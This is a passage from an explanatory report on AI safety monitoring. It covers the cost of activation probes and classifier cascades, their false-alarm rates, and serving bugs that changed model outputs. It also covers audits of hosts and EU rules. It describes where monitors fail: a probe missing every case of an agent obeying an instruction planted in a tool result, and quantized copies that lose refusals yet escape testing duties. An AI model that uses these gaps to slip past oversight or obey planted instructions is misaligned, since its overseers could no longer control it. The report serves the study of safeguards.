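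For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 1/21,000 of what a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to compute, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the older system's rate, attackers would have been expected to find 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate for the two text classifiers in sequence, the expected number is 1.7, so finding only one attack is almost no evidence of an improvement over them. Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell 87%, from 0.38% in the original 2025 system to 0.05%. The later version in the table had already reached 0.073%, and the two text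 classifiers in sequence refused harmless queries less often than the system with the probe.

This probe reads all of the model's layers, and it performed worse when it read fewer. Many of the tools for open serving engines were tested mainly with one layer, so an operator who copies Anthropic's design needs access to more layers than those tests cover.

### OpenAI's monitors and the price of false alarms

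OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to the safeguards of GPT-5.6. They work alongside trained refusals, other classifiers and later reviews of suspicious accounts. OpenAI had already used a cascade for biology, in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology.

OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read a written policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. According to its *Technical report* on the models, this reasoning can take a lot of time and compute, and a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Such reasoning models suit the second stage of a cascade better than the first.

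Besides using compute, monitors can make a model less useful by flagging harmless requests. When a safeguard on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the system switches to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces early data showing that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, but also describes the cybersecurity and biology filters as quite sensitive. Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

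A rate per session isn't comparable with a rate per request. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of requests and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 5% of sessions that contain 100 requests.

### The cost of checking 100 requests

If serving one request takes 1 unit of compute, serving 100 requests without monitoring takes 100 units. Checking every request with a comparable language model adds at most 100 more, and less if the checker only reads the prompt and writes a one-word verdict. A probe that uses a 10,000th of those 100 units adds 0.01.

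For a cascade, Cunningham and colleagues give the cost of monitoring as

C = C_1 + f·C_2,

where C_1 is the cost of the first stage, C_2 that of the second, and f the share of requests sent on. With a probe in front and 8 requests in 100 sent on, this is 0.01 + 8 = 8.01 units. A smaller second-stage model lowers it further. With Anthropic's illustrative figures of 0.1% for the probe and 25% for the classifier, and 5.5% sent on, monitoring adds 0.1 + 0.055 × 25 = 1.5%, close to the 1% that the company reports.

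These calculations assume that reading activations from the engine adds no overhead. The next table adds the slowdowns measured in earlier sections: LMSM's copying inside the CUDA graph reduced throughput by 3.6% at worst, recomputing cached text caused a 2.2-fold slowdown, and attaching the same probe through a Python hook reduced throughput by 65%. The table also includes a cascade that doesn't use activations, because its first stage is a small text classifier that needs 2% as much compute as the main model.

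| Monitoring | No slowdown | Copying in the graph | Recomputing cached text | Python hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on every request | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Small text classifier, 8 sent on | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Probe alone | 100 | 104 | 220 | 286 |
| Probe, 8 sent on | 108 | 112 | 228 | 294 |

The probe cascade should be the cheapest method, but it costs more than having a second large model read everything when a Python hook is used to read activations. The cascade becomes the more expensive option once reading activations makes serving about 1.9 times as expensive.

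Its margin over the text-only cascade is far smaller. A 2% slowdown would erase it, or a 9% slowdown if a text classifier as good as the probe needs 9% of the main model's compute. LMSM reduced throughput by 0.6% to 1.4% on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which keeps the probe ahead, but the reduction could exceed 2% on a 4-billion-parameter model. So the claim that probes add almost no overhead holds for large models on engines with built-in access. On other engines, a small text classifier may add less overhead as the first stage.

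### What activations add to the text

A probe could still be worth a small slowdown if activations contain information useful for monitoring that the text doesn't. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, written at OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing (2025) start from the view that activations hold such information. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, however, Gao (2026) shows that in theory the best possible monitor that reads the whole text is at least as good as the best one that reads activations. The model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the text, the weights and unlimited computing power could work them out.

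Real monitors have limited computing power and training data, and the main model has already done a lot of computation that a small classifier can't repeat. Whether that computation helps a monitor has to be measured. Gao, at Alibaba Cloud, compared three kinds of monitor, using thresholds meant to keep false alarms at or below 5%.

| What the monitor had to detect | Text only | Activations only | Both |
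|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes user messages | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Requests that the model will refuse | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Agents about to obey a planted instruction | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

Activations helped most in the first task, where the text monitor used only simple word patterns. In the other two tasks, the text monitor also used predictions from a separate 14-billion-parameter language model. Activations still added about 11 points for refusals but nothing for agents. With the looser limit of 10%, the gain in the first task shrank to 8 points and could be due to chance.

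Gao reads these results as a warning against assuming that activations contain privileged knowledge. The results also suggest that probes could save money. At the 5% limit, a probe matched or beat a text monitor assisted by a 14-billion-parameter model, with a much smaller computing budget. Copying the activations of one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added 0.067% to the running time with eight requests at once, and no measurable delay with one.

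### From a good score to a usable alarm

Gao mainly criticizes the use of AUROC, which most studies of probes report. In the agent test, a tool result contained a hidden instruction, and the monitor read the model's activations just before its next action. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent then obeyed the instruction. The main monitors' thresholds should have allowed at most 10% false alarms but produced 19% to 20%.

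Part of the trouble is what counts as one case. Gao let the agent try each task ten times and counted an alarm on any safe attempt against the monitor. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of attempts independently, it flags

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

of tasks with ten safe attempts. A developer who measures false alarms per attempt would badly underestimate how often users see them.

Setting a threshold also takes more data than many developers have. Certifying a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000 harmless prompts, and by the same reasoning a 5% limit takes at least 59 independent cases. In a fourth test, with agents using customer-management software, Gao had 23 cases and set no threshold.

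A probe can be trained specifically to perform well at the strict end of the scale. Gao trained one this way in an exploratory run on the refusal task. It caught 81% of cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms, although its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. A similar attempt for the 5% limit failed.

The agent results come from one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. A service that runs each task once would see fewer false alarms per task. Large companies also have far more harmless traffic to test on. Anthropic, for example, measured its refusal rate on a month of real traffic. A small operator with a few dozen test cases is much closer to Gao's situation.

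### Engineering and upkeep

Operation counts leave out the work of building and maintaining the monitor. DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues' tool for exporting activations, took 11,000 lines of CUDA, C++ and Python. Adding an observation point then takes two lines. Building such a tool is a modest one-off expense for a company with a large service, but a small host would probably depend on someone else's tool and wait for it to support each new engine version.

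Each new model needs its own probe, because even fine-tuning a model often breaks its existing one. Anthropic used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in its experiments and from Sonnet 4.5 in the final system. Retraining a probe takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 prompts and trained each design 100 times from different random starting points to pick the best. It takes more resources to collect good labels, which can be reused for the next model, and to test the new probe against attackers. A text classifier avoids most of this work because it can monitor a new model without access to its internals.

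Some researchers call the overhead of keeping a model observable a monitorability tax. The best-known estimate is for written reasoning rather than activations. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more inference compute. For activation probes, the tax was around 1% in the measurements above on a large model with a well-adapted engine. It can exceed 100% when the operator has to give up CUDA graphs or prefix caching.

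### Serving changes that altered live models

Speed optimisations have unintentionally changed what a public model wrote. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In another, a misconfigured optimisation on Google's TPU chips made improbable tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

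The third bug is the most relevant to refusals. Before the engine picks a token, it searches for the most probable candidates. Anthropic used a fast approximate search that was supposed to miss only improbable tokens, but a compiler fault sometimes made it miss the most probable one. Whether this happened depended on the batch size, the operations that ran before and after the search, and even whether debugging tools were on.

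If the most probable token is the first word of a refusal, dropping it could make the model comply. Anthropic doesn't report whether this happened. A probe on the prompt would not have detected the error, which occurred after the last layer and left the activations normal. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations also missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faulty code went live on 25 August, but Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), didn't list Claude Opus 3 as affected until 12 September. Anthropic switched to an exact search and higher precision, and "accepted the minor efficiency impact" because it considers model quality "non-negotiable".

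A later case arose from a change to a programming tool rather than to the inference engine. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change to how Claude Code handled conversations that a user resumed after more than an hour. The tool was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, so that the server had less text to process again, but a bug made it delete the reasoning at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and the shortened conversations no longer matched the cache, so the server had to process text again, which the change was meant to reduce. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after release.

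The two accounts don't mention a loss of safety, but they show that tests of a model before release can miss faults that its serving software introduces later, and that these faults can affect only some requests. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. An operator could do the same with a fixed set of harmful requests. OpenAI added a related caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

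### Audits of hosts

Many companies serve other developers' open-weight models, and customers can't see which format they use. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check from outside. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests statistically whether the two sets of replies could come from the same distribution. Of 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 failed the test.

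A failed test shows that the service behaves differently from the published weights, but not why. The host may have quantized the model, changed the sampling settings or made a mistake. A failure also doesn't show that the service is less safe, because the test compares replies in general, not refusals in particular. To check safety, an auditor would need to add harmful requests and judge the answers.

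### Rules on the served model

Company safety frameworks mostly tie their safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic's ASL-3 level, for example, applies when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. A quantized copy would rarely be more capable than the original, so refusing less often wouldn't push it over this kind of threshold.

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Article 55, which sets out this duty, doesn't explicitly require the tested copy to have the same number format, cache settings or serving engine as the one customers use, and it contains no reference to activations. Article 92 allows the European Commission to request access to a model through its API or other technical means, including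 source code, which could presumably extend to activations.

Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a guide to these duties, agree to give independent evaluators access to the most capable versions of their models on the market. A 4-bit build is rarely the most capable version, so a provider could keep that promise without letting evaluators test it.

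Hosts of open models have even fewer duties under these rules. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies another's model as a provider only if the modification takes, as a rough threshold, more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Rounding the weights to 4 bits takes a tiny fraction of that. A host could therefore quantize an open model, removing many of its refusals, and still have no duty under Article 55 to test the result.
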